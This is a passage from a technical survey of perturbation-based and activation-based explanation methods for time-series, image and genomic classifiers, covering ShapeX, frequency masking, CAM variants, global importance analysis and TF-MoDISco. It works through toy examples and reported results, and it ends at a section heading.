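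With a baseline of 0, the dip gets a score of zero because its value is already 0, and the neighbouring steps are marked as important instead. A baseline of 2, the resting level, gives a sensible map, but the resting level of a real recording drifts, so no single baseline works for the whole recording.

The last row uses Rezaei and Liu's difference space, which describes the series by its first value and the changes after it, here 2, 0, −2, 2, 0. A change of 0 means the value stayed the same, whatever its level, and the map marks the fall and the recovery. The disadvantage is that removing one change shifts every later value. Without the −2, the series becomes 2, 2, 2, 4, 4.

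This requires no retraining. If $F$ converts a series into the new description and $F^{-1}$ converts it back, the wrapped model $M'(z)=M(F^{-1}(z))$ computes the same outputs as the original model $M$, and any explanation method can perturb $z$ instead of the series. On heartbeats from the ECG5000 dataset, switching to differences raised the sparsity of occlusion maps for a ResNet from 0.28 to 0.75, where 1 means that a single entry has all the importance. Zeroing the entries with non-negligible DeepLift scores changed the predicted label for 4% of recordings in the time domain and for 100% in the difference space. The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because zeroing a difference also shifts the rest of the recording.

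### The same moment in overlapping windows

Monitoring systems often cut a long recording into overlapping windows and classify each one, so the same heartbeat can appear near the end of one window and near the start of a later one. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether the heartbeat's time steps keep their relative importance across windows.

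They placed each series from five datasets at the beginning, middle or end of one channel in a larger frame and filled the rest with random noise. The frame had four channels and was five thirds as long as the series. They trained three kinds of network on all these versions: an LSTM, which reads one time step after another, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. Then they compared how the maps ranked the same data points in different positions, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the averages for Feature Ablation, the single-location method.

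| Data | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Demand | 0.868 | 0.247 | −0.049 |
| Wine | 0.843 | 0.220 | −0.110 |
| Italy Power Demand | 0.531 | −0.004 | 0.054 |
| Two Lead ECG | 0.738 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| Mote Strain | 0.632 | −0.031 | 0.093 |

If the network were exactly shift-invariant, the baseline constant, and the surroundings shifted along with the data, τ would be 1. On three of the five datasets, the convolutional network's rankings were essentially unrelated, which is a severe practical failure of equivariance. The experiment does not identify the cause, because the surroundings were noise, the networks did not have to be invariant, and Balestra and colleagues do not report how much the outputs changed between positions.

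The LSTM's high scores are misleading. It relied mostly on the last time steps of the frame, so its maps highlighted those steps wherever the data was placed. For Power Demand, none of the top-ranked entries belonged to the real series when the data was placed in the middle or at the end of the frame.

Some disagreement between windows is also correct. Suppose a long recording has runs of three ones at steps 3–5 and 9–11, and the toy model with max pooling reads twelve steps at a time. In the window from step 1 to step 12, every single-location effect is zero, because either run alone is enough. In the window from step 4 to step 15, only the later run is complete, so steps 9, 10 and 11 each have an effect of 1. Their values have not changed, but the output now depends on them. A monitoring system that smoothed its maps across windows would hide this change.

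### How ShapeX finds and scores segments

A shapelet is a short shape that helps to distinguish one class of time series from another. The method ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, introduced, uses learned shapelets to decide which time steps to remove together. It works as follows:

1. Slide each of $N$ shapelets along the series as a convolution kernel. At every time step $t$, a softmax turns the $N$ responses into positive activations $A_{t,n}$ that add up to 1.
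2. Train the shapelets on labelled series so that the activations predict the class, each shapelet resembles the stretch where it responds most strongly, and the shapelets differ from one another.
3. For the series to be explained, collect all time steps where shapelet $n$ has an activation above a threshold $\Omega$. These steps form segment $n$.
4. To remove a segment, replace it with a straight line between its end values:

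$$B_t=X_{\text{start}}+\frac{t-t_{\text{start}}}{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{start}}}\,(X_{\text{end}}-X_{\text{start}}).$$

5. Run the classifier on different combinations of segments and compute each segment's Shapley value. To save time, ShapeX considers only combinations of segments that connect in time, directly or through others, to the one it is scoring.

The segments come from convolutions and a fixed threshold, so when the signal shifts, both the segments and the straight line shift with it, except near the borders. The whole map is therefore equivariant to shifts if the classifier is shift-invariant. Fixed blocks of time steps lack this property.

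The straight line also removes the dip in the series 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, because replacing steps 2 to 4 with a line from 2 to 2 makes the series flat. But the line keeps the segment's end values, so it removes a shape only if the segment begins and ends outside that shape. If a segment covers exactly the three ones of signal A, the line runs from 1 to 1 and removes nothing.

Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on synthetic series of 800 steps with inserted motifs. The class depended on either the number of motifs or their type, and the motifs were either as high as the background wave or higher. They had labels marking the relevant steps for these series and for an ECG dataset. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked step scores above every unmarked one.

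| Data | Transformer: best competitor | Transformer: ShapeX | Convolutional: best competitor | Convolutional: ShapeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of motifs, equal height | 0.476 | 0.641 | 0.349 | 0.620 |
| Number of motifs, higher | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.410 | 0.810 |
| Type of motif, equal height | 0.248 | 0.610 | 0.343 | 0.695 |
| Type of motif, higher | 0.390 | 0.679 | 0.353 | 0.679 |
| ECG | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.673 | 0.720 |

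The learned shapes matter much more than the straight line used to fill removed segments. On the ECG data, replacing the line with zeros lowered the transformer's score only to 0.709, while training without the term that makes shapelets resemble the data lowered it to 0.240.

ShapeX was also tested on 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a large collection of time series from many fields. These datasets have no labels for which time steps matter, so the test replaced the steps that each map ranked lowest and measured how well the classifier still worked. Average classifier performance was highest with ShapeX's maps at every amount of replacement. The test favours maps made of whole stretches, though, because keeping only scattered steps destroys a shape even if each of those steps matters.

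### Two limits of learned shapelets

ShapeX puts all the places where a shapelet's activation exceeds the threshold into the same segment. If one shapelet matches both runs in signal B, ShapeX removes both together. With max pooling, the output then falls from 1 to 0, so the map shows the evidence that single-location removal missed. However, the map looks the same whether the model needs both runs or only one.

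*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ShapeX, changed this by treating each contiguous stretch as a separate player. The two runs would then get Shapley values of 1/2 each. CoLaX also adjusts the activations using a learned summary of the whole series, because the same spike may mean something different during exercise than at rest. Its average score on the four synthetic datasets was 0.888, compared with 0.685 for ShapeX. On the ECG data the score rose only slightly, from 0.723 to 0.741, and ShapeX did better on two related measures.

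The more serious limit is that the shapelets come from a separate model, which learns from the labels rather than from the classifier. The classifier's outputs determine the Shapley values, but only for the segments that the shapelets pick out. If the classifier relies on a shape that no shapelet matches, that shape is not a player and cannot receive a score.

The model that proposes the segments can differ from the classifier being explained. Zhang and colleagues examined the prediction head that ShapeX uses during training and found that, on one heartbeat dataset, it relied on artefacts at the end of the recording and labelled an abnormal beat as normal. This shows that the model that proposes the segments can learn a shortcut of its own. The example does not measure faithfulness because, as they note, this head is not the classifier being explained.

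ShapeX's ECG scores were also nearly the same for a transformer (0.723), a convolutional network (0.720) and an LSTM (0.721). Huang and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the shapelets determine most of the map, regardless of the classifier being explained.

They also describe the Shapley values as causal effects on the model's output. This is true in the sense that replacing a segment changes the output, but the same is true of every perturbation method. Their proof assumes that a segment's effect does not depend on which other segments are present. The two runs in signal B violate this assumption under max pooling.

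### Do equal-length segments work as well?

Cutting a series into equal pieces avoids the separate training phase needed to learn shapelets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares equal pieces with seven methods that adapt the cuts to the data. Most of these methods look for points where the signal's statistical behaviour changes. The study used five datasets, ranging from hand movements recorded over 150 steps to the brightness of stars over 4,767 steps, and four classifiers. Two of these classifiers, ResNet and MiniRocket, use convolutions.

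The segmentation method made little difference for most combinations of dataset and classifier, so Papadeas and colleagues recommend equal-length segments as the simplest choice. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method, although their reported results compare methods, not numbers of segments.

In ShapeX's own tests on two datasets, equal-length segments did clearly worse than shapelets. This is compatible with the SHAP study's finding, because the seven methods in that study aren't designed to find shapes that distinguish the classes. A change in a signal's average level may be unrelated to the evidence a classifier uses.

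The main exception was the star data with a ResNet, where three of the methods produced very uneven segments. Whether these methods scored better or worse than the others depended on the values that the evaluation used to replace time steps. Uneven segments also make it harder to decide how to colour a map. Suppose two segments each have a Shapley value of 1/2, but one lasts 3 steps and the other 30. If every step gets its segment's full value, both segments look equally bright, and the steps of the longer one add up to 15. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the value by the segment's length, which gives 1/6 and 1/60 per step. This improved the evaluation scores in most cases and has no real effect when segments are equally long. Readers need to know which convention a map follows, since the first shows a segment's total importance and the second its importance per step.

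The study also compared two baselines (called "backgrounds" in SHAP): zero and the average of the training series at each time step. They usually performed similarly. With MiniRocket on two movement datasets, the average did better on one evaluation measure, but zero did better on the other measure for one of these datasets. Papadeas and colleagues favour the average when the results differ, because it is more realistic.

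For a shift-invariant model, however, the average has a drawback that these tests don't measure. The average usually varies from step to step, so the map may not shift when the signal does. If every training recording has a heartbeat in the middle, so does the average. Replacing a stretch in the middle then inserts part of a heartbeat, while replacing a stretch near the edge does not.

### Removing a frequency

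Some signals have no important moment at all. A worn engine may hum at a particular pitch throughout the recording, so the evidence is everywhere in time but concentrated at one frequency. The discrete Fourier transform describes a series of $T$ steps as a sum of waves, with one complex coefficient for each frequency $m$:

$$\hat x_m=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t\,e^{-2\pi i\,mt/T}.$$

The size of $\hat x_m$ is the strength of the wave that completes $m$ cycles over the series, and its angle, the phase, determines where the peaks lie. Putting the shifted series $x'_t=x_{t-k}$ into the formula, with indices that wrap around, gives

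$$\hat x'_m=e^{-2\pi i\,mk/T}\,\hat x_m.$$

The extra factor has size 1, so a cyclic shift changes only the phase.

Let $R_B$ remove a band of frequencies $B$ by multiplying their coefficients by 0 and all others by 1. (For a real signal, $B$ must contain $T-m$ whenever it contains $m$.) A shift $g$ also multiplies each coefficient by a number, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so $R_B(gx)=g\,R_B(x)$. For a shift-invariant model $f$, the effect of removing the band is therefore

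$$e_B(gx)=f(gx)-f\big(g\,R_B(x)\big)=f(x)-f\big(R_B(x)\big)=e_B(x).$$

When the signal shifts, a single-location map has to shift with it, but the score of a frequency band stays the same. This holds for any filter that multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a fixed number. It does not hold if a method scores the real and imaginary parts of a coefficient separately, because a shift changes how the coefficient's magnitude is divided between them. It also does not hold for one option in *timeXplain* (2020), an early method of this kind, which replaces a band with the same band from another recording. The score can then change because the replacement band does not shift with the signal.

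The table shows the effect of removing each frequency from the toy model's inputs under max pooling. Zero cycles stands for the signal's mean.

| Cycles around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A (one run) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Signal B (two runs) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Signal B's frequency map is not blank, unlike its single-location map, because every wave passes through both runs and removing one wave can weaken both runs at once. But a reader could not tell from signal A's row that the model detects three consecutive ones, because a short shape consists of many frequencies and the map divides the evidence among them.

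Explanations based on frequencies therefore suit hums better than heartbeats. On recordings of engine noise, Rezaei and Liu found that occlusion maps for a ResNet had a sparsity of 0.88 over frequencies, compared with 0.24 over time steps. For most explanation methods, the maps of heartbeats were sparsest in the difference space. *FreqLens (2026)* similarly argues that scores for time steps cannot directly identify periodic patterns in forecasting.

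### Random and learned frequency masks

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, applied the random masks of RISE to Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, then converted the remaining frequencies back into a signal before each run of the network. In one test, a network had to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal. FreqRISE ranked the correct frequencies first every time. Integrated Gradients scored 99.1% on this ranking for a network trained on nearly clean signals, but only 52.4% for one trained on noisy signals.

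In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) replaced random masks with a learned one. A bank of filters splits the signal into frequency bands, and an optimiser searches for a small set of bands that preserves the prediction. The next table shows the average probability of the correct class when only the top 10% of frequencies remain.

| Task | Random choice | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|
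| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.638 | 0.746 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| Abnormal heartbeat | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

The last two rows are weak evidence about the methods, because even a random choice preserves most of the probability. FLEXtime's clearest advantage is on sleep stages and spoken digits.

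Its filters also avoid a problem with setting coefficients to zero, which cuts off frequencies abruptly and always causes oscillations known as ringing. When Brüsch and colleagues kept only the frequencies from 124 to 130 Hz in a recording of a man saying "one", the result contained ringing that a smoother filter did not produce. The ringing may change the network's output, and the map then attributes that change to the removed frequencies.

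### Time against frequency

A frequency map's invariance means that it cannot show when anything happened. FLEXtime's average map for one stage of sleep had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz. The peak near 13 Hz matches sleep spindles, which are bursts of 12 to 14 Hz, but the map does not show when a spindle occurred. The same stage also features K-complexes, brief waves that are localised mainly in time rather than in frequency. A doctor who wants to check a single abnormal heartbeat also needs to know when it occurred.

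The short-time Fourier transform recovers some of this information by computing a separate spectrum for each of many short, overlapping windows. But no method can make both time and frequency sharp. If $\sigma_t$ is the spread of a signal's energy in seconds and $\sigma_f$ its spread in hertz, then

$$\sigma_t\,\sigma_f\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4\pi}.$$

FreqRISE's windows for speech contain 455 samples at 8,000 samples per second, so they last 57 milliseconds and their frequencies are about 18 Hz apart. This spacing is fine enough to locate the pitch of a man's voice, which typically lies between 90 and 150 Hz. Windows of 5 milliseconds would locate a sound more precisely in time, but their frequencies would be 200 Hz apart, which is too coarse to measure that pitch.

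The best compromise depends on the task. Brüsch and colleagues removed between 5% and 50% of the most important entries and averaged the remaining probability of the correct class, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Time (RISE) | Frequency (FreqRISE) | Time and frequency (FreqRISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

Digits differ in the order of their sounds as well as in their frequencies, so it makes sense that using both time and frequency helps. Pitch alone reveals much about a speaker's gender, and adding time did not help. The columns are not strictly comparable, because a tenth of the time steps and a tenth of the frequencies are different amounts of signal.

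Restoring location also changes the symmetry, because a time-frequency map has to shift along its time axis when the recording shifts, as a single-location map does. FreqRISE's windows start 35 samples (about 4 milliseconds) apart, so even with wrap-around edges, the transform shifts exactly with the recording only when the shift is a multiple of 35 samples.

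## Explaining the shared pattern rather than its location

Perturbation maps score parts of the input, such as pixels, regions, stretches of time or frequency bands, but they do not directly show which pattern the network detects. For signal A, the toy model and a model that counts ones anywhere had the same single-location map. To identify the pattern, researchers examine the network's internal responses, insert candidate patterns into new inputs, or collect, from many inputs, the stretches that the network treats alike.

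### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, the readout. Let $A^k_p$ be the response of filter $k$ at location $p$ in the last convolutional layer, $n$ the number of locations, $w^c_k$ the readout's weight from filter $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant. The class score is

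$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac1n\sum_p A^k_p=b_c+\frac1n\sum_p M_c(p),\qquad M_c(p)=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_p.$$

The second step only changes the order of addition, so apart from the constant, the score equals the average of $M_c(p)$ over all locations. The grid of local evidence values $M_c(p)$ is the class activation map, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

With mean pooling, the toy model's class activation map is its feature map. For signal B, the map is 1 at positions 4 and 10, so it counts each of the two runs once, whereas the single-location effects count each run three times.

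Setting every filter's response at location $p$ to zero lowers the score by exactly $M_c(p)/n$, regardless of which other locations are already zero. $M_c(p)/n$ is therefore both the effect of zeroing that cell of the feature map alone and the cell's Shapley value. For perturbations of the input, these two quantities can differ because the steps before the last feature map are nonlinear.

With max pooling, the map for signal B still shows both runs, but its values no longer average or add up to the output, and nothing in it indicates that one run is enough. Zhou and colleagues also argued that average pooling trains a network to respond to the whole object, because weak responses lower the average, while max pooling needs only one distinctive part. In their 2015 tests with GoogLeNet, the two versions classified photographs about equally well, and average pooling located objects slightly better,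 as predicted. When five guesses were allowed, boxes drawn around the brightest part of the map missed the object in 43.0% of cases with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling.

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, replaced the weights $w^c_k$ with Shapley values, treating each filter's whole feature map as a player. Their fast method, LIFT-CAM, computes these values exactly if the readout is linear. With mean pooling, a filter's Shapley value is its weight times its average response. Multiplying this value by the feature map counts the strength of the response twice, so the new map, unlike the original, does not average to the score or divide it exactly among locations.

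### Networks that flatten instead of pooling

If a network flattens its last feature map, the readout has a separate weight $w^c_{k,p}$ for every filter and location. Grad-CAM, an extension of class activation mapping, averages the gradient over all locations to get one coefficient per filter. This changes nothing with mean pooling, because the gradient is the same at every location, but with flattening it can highlight locations that do not affect the output.

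Suppose the toy model's readout has a weight of 1 at positions 1 to 6 and 0 at positions 7 to 12. Signal B then scores 1, entirely because of its first run. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 1/2, so it gives both runs the same score. On the ring, the Grad-CAM map is the map of the network averaged over all twelve shifts, so it hides the sensitivity to position just as averaging maps over shifts does.

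Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each response by its own gradient and sums over the filters:

$$M^{\text{HiRes}}_c(p)=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p}\,A^k_p.$$

If a single linear layer follows the feature map, the gradient is $w^c_{k,p}$, and these values add up to the class score minus the constant. In the example, HiResCAM gives 1 at position 4 and 0 at position 10.

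Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a trained network. In a VGG16-style classifier, they fixed at zero all the weights applied to the bottom nine of the last feature map's fourteen rows, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The network still put the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. The test images showed two animals of the same kind, one of them in the bottom 54 rows.

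Their measure divides the magnitude of the map in that strip (the root of the summed squares) by the magnitude of the whole map. This ratio should be 0, and a completely flat map would score 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on photographs joined from two pictures and 0.22 on generated images. Six other variants scored between 0.19 and 0.56, while only HiResCAM scored 0.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive in the invisible area for an untrained network with one convolutional layer and more than 20 filters. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network. With random weights, the sum behind each score is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average becomes positive because Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero.

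### A feature-map cell is not an input location

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM made an error in the other direction. Its map was zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was unable to affect the network's output. The strip in between, more than a third of the image, could affect the output through cells higher up in the feature map but could never appear on HiResCAM's map.

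All these methods can mark the wrong place because their last step stretches the small feature map over the image. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a cell's response reflects a pattern within its receptive field, the part of the input that can influence the cell. The derivation of the class score does not specify where in that field the pattern lies. On the ring, take the filter $h_p=x_{p+5}$ with mean pooling. A single 1 at position 9 produces a response at position 4, so the class activation map marks position 4, where the input is 0. This happens even though the model is shift-invariant, its map follows every shift, and the map's values average exactly to the output. Weight sharing makes the offset between pattern and response the same everywhere but does not require it to be zero.

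In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) looked for such displacements in trained networks. They changed an image in 500 small steps to drive one cell of a 7-by-7 feature map to zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer network given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In a 34-layer face-recognition network, each cell depended on a fairly fixed area nearby, but in the 50- and 101-layer versions, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

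This evidence consists of example pictures, and the procedure finds only one of many ways to silence a cell. The examples show that the cells can depend on distant pixels, but not how often class activation maps are misleading.

### How a cue's influence spreads through the layers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured the spread more directly. In the toy model, even one layer can move a position's influence. Removing position 3 from signal A changes the feature map only at position 4. Replacing the response at position 3 of the feature map would therefore have no effect, although the output depends on position 3 of the input.

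For a photograph, Wang and Lu choose a cue, such as the background, and make a matching picture without it. They run the network on both. At one layer, they take the run with the cue and replace its internal states at the cue's location with the states from the other run. The remaining layers then produce a new score. They repeat this separately for every layer, and compute two quantities:

$$L_l=\frac{\sum_{u\in Q}a_l(u)}{\sum_u a_l(u)},\qquad W_l=\frac{S_c(x)-S_c^{(l)}}{S_c(x)-S_c(x^-)}.$$

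Here $x^-$ is the picture without the cue, $a_l(u)$ is the size of the difference between the two runs at unit $u$ of layer $l$, $Q$ contains the units at the cue's location, and $S_c^{(l)}$ is the score after the replacement. The locality $L_l$ is the share of the difference that is still at the cue's original location. The withdrawability $W_l$ is 1 if replacing the states there has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 if the replacement has no effect.

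Wang and Lu used two datasets with misleading cues. Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird, and UrbanCars shows cars with a typical background and a typical accompanying object. They analyzed only cues whose removal lowered the class score by at least a set amount. They define "lock-in" as the layer from which $W_l$ stays below a threshold for several layers in a row.

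| Data | Network | Locality fell before withdrawability (%) | Stable lock-in (%) | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7 | 90.8 | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 88.5 | 93.1 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 82.9 | 89.4 | 0.62 |

A depth of 0.61 means 61% of the way through the network. In most cases, then, the cue's influence first spread to other places while its original place still controlled the output, and the original place lost that control later. The depth varied between images. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the middle half of cases lay between 0.54 and 0.69. A second test supports the idea that lock-in is a real change. Wang and Lu tried to correct the network by reconstructing the cue-free states, and in 83% to 91% of cases the best layer for this came before lock-in.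 Accuracy on the hardest combination of object and cue was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher with the best early correction than with the best late one.

For a network with mean pooling and a linear readout, such as ResNet-50, the withdrawability at the last feature map has a simple meaning. Substituting the formula for the class score gives

$$W=\frac{\sum_{p\in Q}\big[M_c(p;x)-M_c(p;x^-)\big]}{\sum_{p}\big[M_c(p;x)-M_c(p;x^-)\big]}.$$

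$W$ is the share of the change in the class activation map that lies at the cue's location. If $W$ is still low at that layer, most of the cue's evidence appears elsewhere on the map. A reader could see a bright bird and conclude that the network used the bird, when the surrounding water produced much of the brightness.

Wang and Lu describe classifiers as continuing to use a cue after its removal, but they remove it inside the network. Removing the cue from the picture removes its whole effect, since that effect is the denominator of $W_l$. The result is therefore evidence against reading input locations from late layers, but not against perturbing the input. Many of the cues were entire backgrounds surrounding the object, so smaller cues might spread less.

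### Inserting a pattern instead of removing it

A perturbation can also add something. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, formalised a test that starts with many background sequences and writes the same pattern into each. Let $x_n$ be the $n$-th of $N$ backgrounds, and $x_n^{\varphi,i}$ the same background with the pattern $\varphi$ written in from position $i$. The global importance of the pattern is the average change in output:

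$$I(\varphi,i)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[f\big(x_n^{\varphi,i}\big)-f(x_n)\Big].$$

Averaging over varied backgrounds reduces the influence of whatever else a particular sequence contains.

The next table applies the test to four models, using a blank ring as the only background. All four have the same single-location map for signal A, but each has a different row.

| Model | Ones at 3–5 | Ones at 4–6 | Ones at 3–5 and 9–11 | Ones at 1, 5 and 9 |
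|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, max pooling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toy model, sum pooling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toy model, max pooling, stride of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts ones anywhere, minus 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The last column separates the run detectors from the model that counts ones anywhere.

The choice of backgrounds matters as much for inserting a pattern as the choice of baseline does for removing one. If coin tosses set each position in the ring to zero or one, 2,597 of the 4,096 possible signals already contain a run of three. With max pooling, inserting another run into those signals doesn't change the output, so the average effect falls from 1 to 0.37. Redundancy can hide the effect of inserting a pattern just as it hides the effect of removing one, so good backgrounds should rarely contain the pattern already.

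### Single-letter mutations and the RBFOX1 protein

Koo and colleagues applied their method to ResidualBind, a convolutional network that predicts how strongly a protein binds to RNA sequences about 40 letters long. One such protein, RBFOX1, is known to prefer the motif UGCAUG.

The standard explanation in genomics is a single-letter mutation map, also called *in silico* mutagenesis. It replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives and records the change in the prediction. A 41-letter sequence therefore requires 123 altered inputs. This is single-location perturbation with three baselines at every position. Koo and colleagues show the maps of two sequences with high predicted binding. One contains an intact UGCAUG, which the map marks. In the other, even the closest match to UGCAUG differs from it by at least two letters, and the map marks several weaker sites.

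The maps suggest that several weak sites can replace one strong site and that their spacing may matter, but they do not measure how much another site would add to the predicted binding. To measure this, Koo and colleagues inserted one, two or three copies of the motif into 1,000 artificial sequences. Predicted binding rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, both for UGCAUG and for the weaker AGAAUG. The combined effect was smaller when two copies were very close together, which makes physical sense because two bound proteins would obstruct each other.

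ResidualBind adds up the effects of separate sites, much as sum pooling would. This additivity holds for the model's output, a log-transformed binding score, but need not hold on other scales.

The same test can search for motifs that were not specified in advance. Koo and colleagues inserted every possible six-letter sequence at the same place, and UGCAUG had the largest effect. When they changed single letters of this motif, the effects correlated significantly with laboratory measurements of how tightly RBFOX1 binds the same variants. This mutation map averages over 1,000 surrounding sequences, so it describes the motif, whereas an ordinary one describes a single sequence containing it.

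Koo and colleagues acknowledge that using the method to study anything more complex than a short motif requires a hypothesis to test, which mutation maps can help suggest. The artificial sequences must also resemble the training data, or the network's output for them may be meaningless. Seven ways of generating backgrounds, from shuffled letters to real sequences, gave consistent results in their experiment. They attribute this partly to the unusually diverse sequences they used, and recommend repeating the check on other data.

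### Sweeping the position

Moving the inserted pattern along the sequence tests invariance directly. Suppose that the model is invariant under shifts and that a shifted background is as likely as the original. Shifting an altered sequence by $k$ places gives a shifted background with the pattern at $i+k$. The output stays the same, and averaging over backgrounds gives

$$I(\varphi,i+k)=I(\varphi,i).$$

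The curve of $I$ against position must then be flat, apart from sampling noise. For the toy model with a stride of 2 and a blank background, the curve instead alternates between 1 and 0.

A flat curve for one pattern does not prove that the model is invariant for others. Bumps in a curve may come from backgrounds that differ along the sequence, even if the model is invariant. One of Koo and colleagues' background models reproduces the average letter frequencies at each position, so its backgrounds can differ in this way. Shuffled sequences are more uniform along their length.

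ResidualBind is not built to be invariant to position, since it pools over blocks of ten positions and then applies separate weights to the blocks. Koo and colleagues took sequences with a motif in the centre and inserted a stretch of alternating G and C near either end. They found that, for nearly all the proteins, the network had learned a bias towards G and C at the 3′ end. They do not know why, but suspect a step in the laboratory procedure caused it. A mutation map of a single sequence could show that these letters matter, but not that their effect depends on their position.

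*A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) carries out a much larger sweep, inserting motifs into moderately expressed genes across the 500 letters on either side of each gene's start and end. It inserts each motif at every tenth position and gives the ten motifs in a family different offsets, so that together they cover every position. This is efficient for finding broad trends, but it would miss the alternation caused by a stride of 2, because each motif lands only on odd positions or only on even ones.

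### Insertion and removal in recent genomics

Later studies have extended the method to pairs of motifs and to other molecules. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) inserted 138 pairs of motifs into background DNA and used models for 189 cell types to see where two motifs reinforce each other, averaging each result over 100 sequences and five trained models. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* (2025) used 25,000 real training sequences as backgrounds to test what makes short protein fragments clump together. The software *inMOTIFin* (2026) automates such insertions and can generate backgrounds with a chosen share of G and C.

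Removing whole motifs is also still common. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* (2026) disrupts candidate motifs in real DNA and labels them activating, repressive or neutral using predictions from AlphaGenome, a large sequence model. A motif with a strong effect alone could be labeled neutral if a working substitute is nearby. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (2026), a study of how DNA sequence positions nucleosomes (the protein spools that DNA winds around), suggests that this concern is realistic. In its model, combinations of motifs form barriers that resist motif perturbation.

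Inserting a redundant motif into a neutral background would reveal its separate effect. Insertion fails when a motif works only with a partner that the background lacks. A motif is probably redundant if inserting it has a large effect but removing it has none. If removal has a large effect but insertion has none, the motif probably depends on something around it.

### Clustering high-scoring segments with TF-MoDISco

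Someone who has no candidate pattern can look for one in the explanations of many inputs. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a widely used method for DNA. They cluster stretches of the input instead of inspecting the network's filters because several filters often cooperate to detect one motif, so a single filter may look redundant or meaningless. The method works as follows:

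1. Compute an importance score for every letter of every sequence, for example with DeepLIFT.
2. Add up the scores in a sliding window and compare the totals with those expected from noise, which can come from shuffled sequences.
3. In each sequence, take the window with the most extreme total, extend it on both sides, discard windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeat. The results are called seqlets.
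4. Group the seqlets by the prediction tasks they affect, and compare them in pairs within each group. A quick comparison of short letter combinations finds likely neighbours, and a slower one then compares their scores in detail.
5. Cluster similar seqlets into motifs.

The method discards the location of each seqlet and keeps the pattern, which suits a detector with shared weights. It would also distinguish the toy model from the one that counts ones anywhere. If we apply the method to both models on many signals with exactly three ones, the high-scoring positions are always three in a row for the toy model but often scattered for the counting model.

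But clustering can't recover a pattern that the scores miss. With max pooling, every single-location score for signal B is zero, so neither run becomes a seqlet. The method can still find the pattern in any inputs that contain only one run, but it will underestimate how often the network detects it, and may miss a motif that nearly always occurs in several copies. Shapley values would avoid this because they give each run in signal B a total of 1/2.

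The opposite error is also possible. If fewer than 3% of all windows pass the noise threshold, the default settings lower the threshold until 3% do, so some segments go forward even when hardly any stand out. The later clustering may discard them, but a seqlet by itself is weak evidence that the network has learned something.

The scores need not come from a neural network. *Conservation of regulatory elements with highly diverged sequences across large evolutionary distances* (2025) ran a newer version of the software on scores from a support vector machine for 9,000 mouse sequences and 15,000 chicken enhancers, then matched the resulting motifs against a database of known ones. A match shows that a motif is biologically plausible, but not how much the model's output depends on it, which an insertion test would measure.

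### Clustering internal responses with ECLAD-ts

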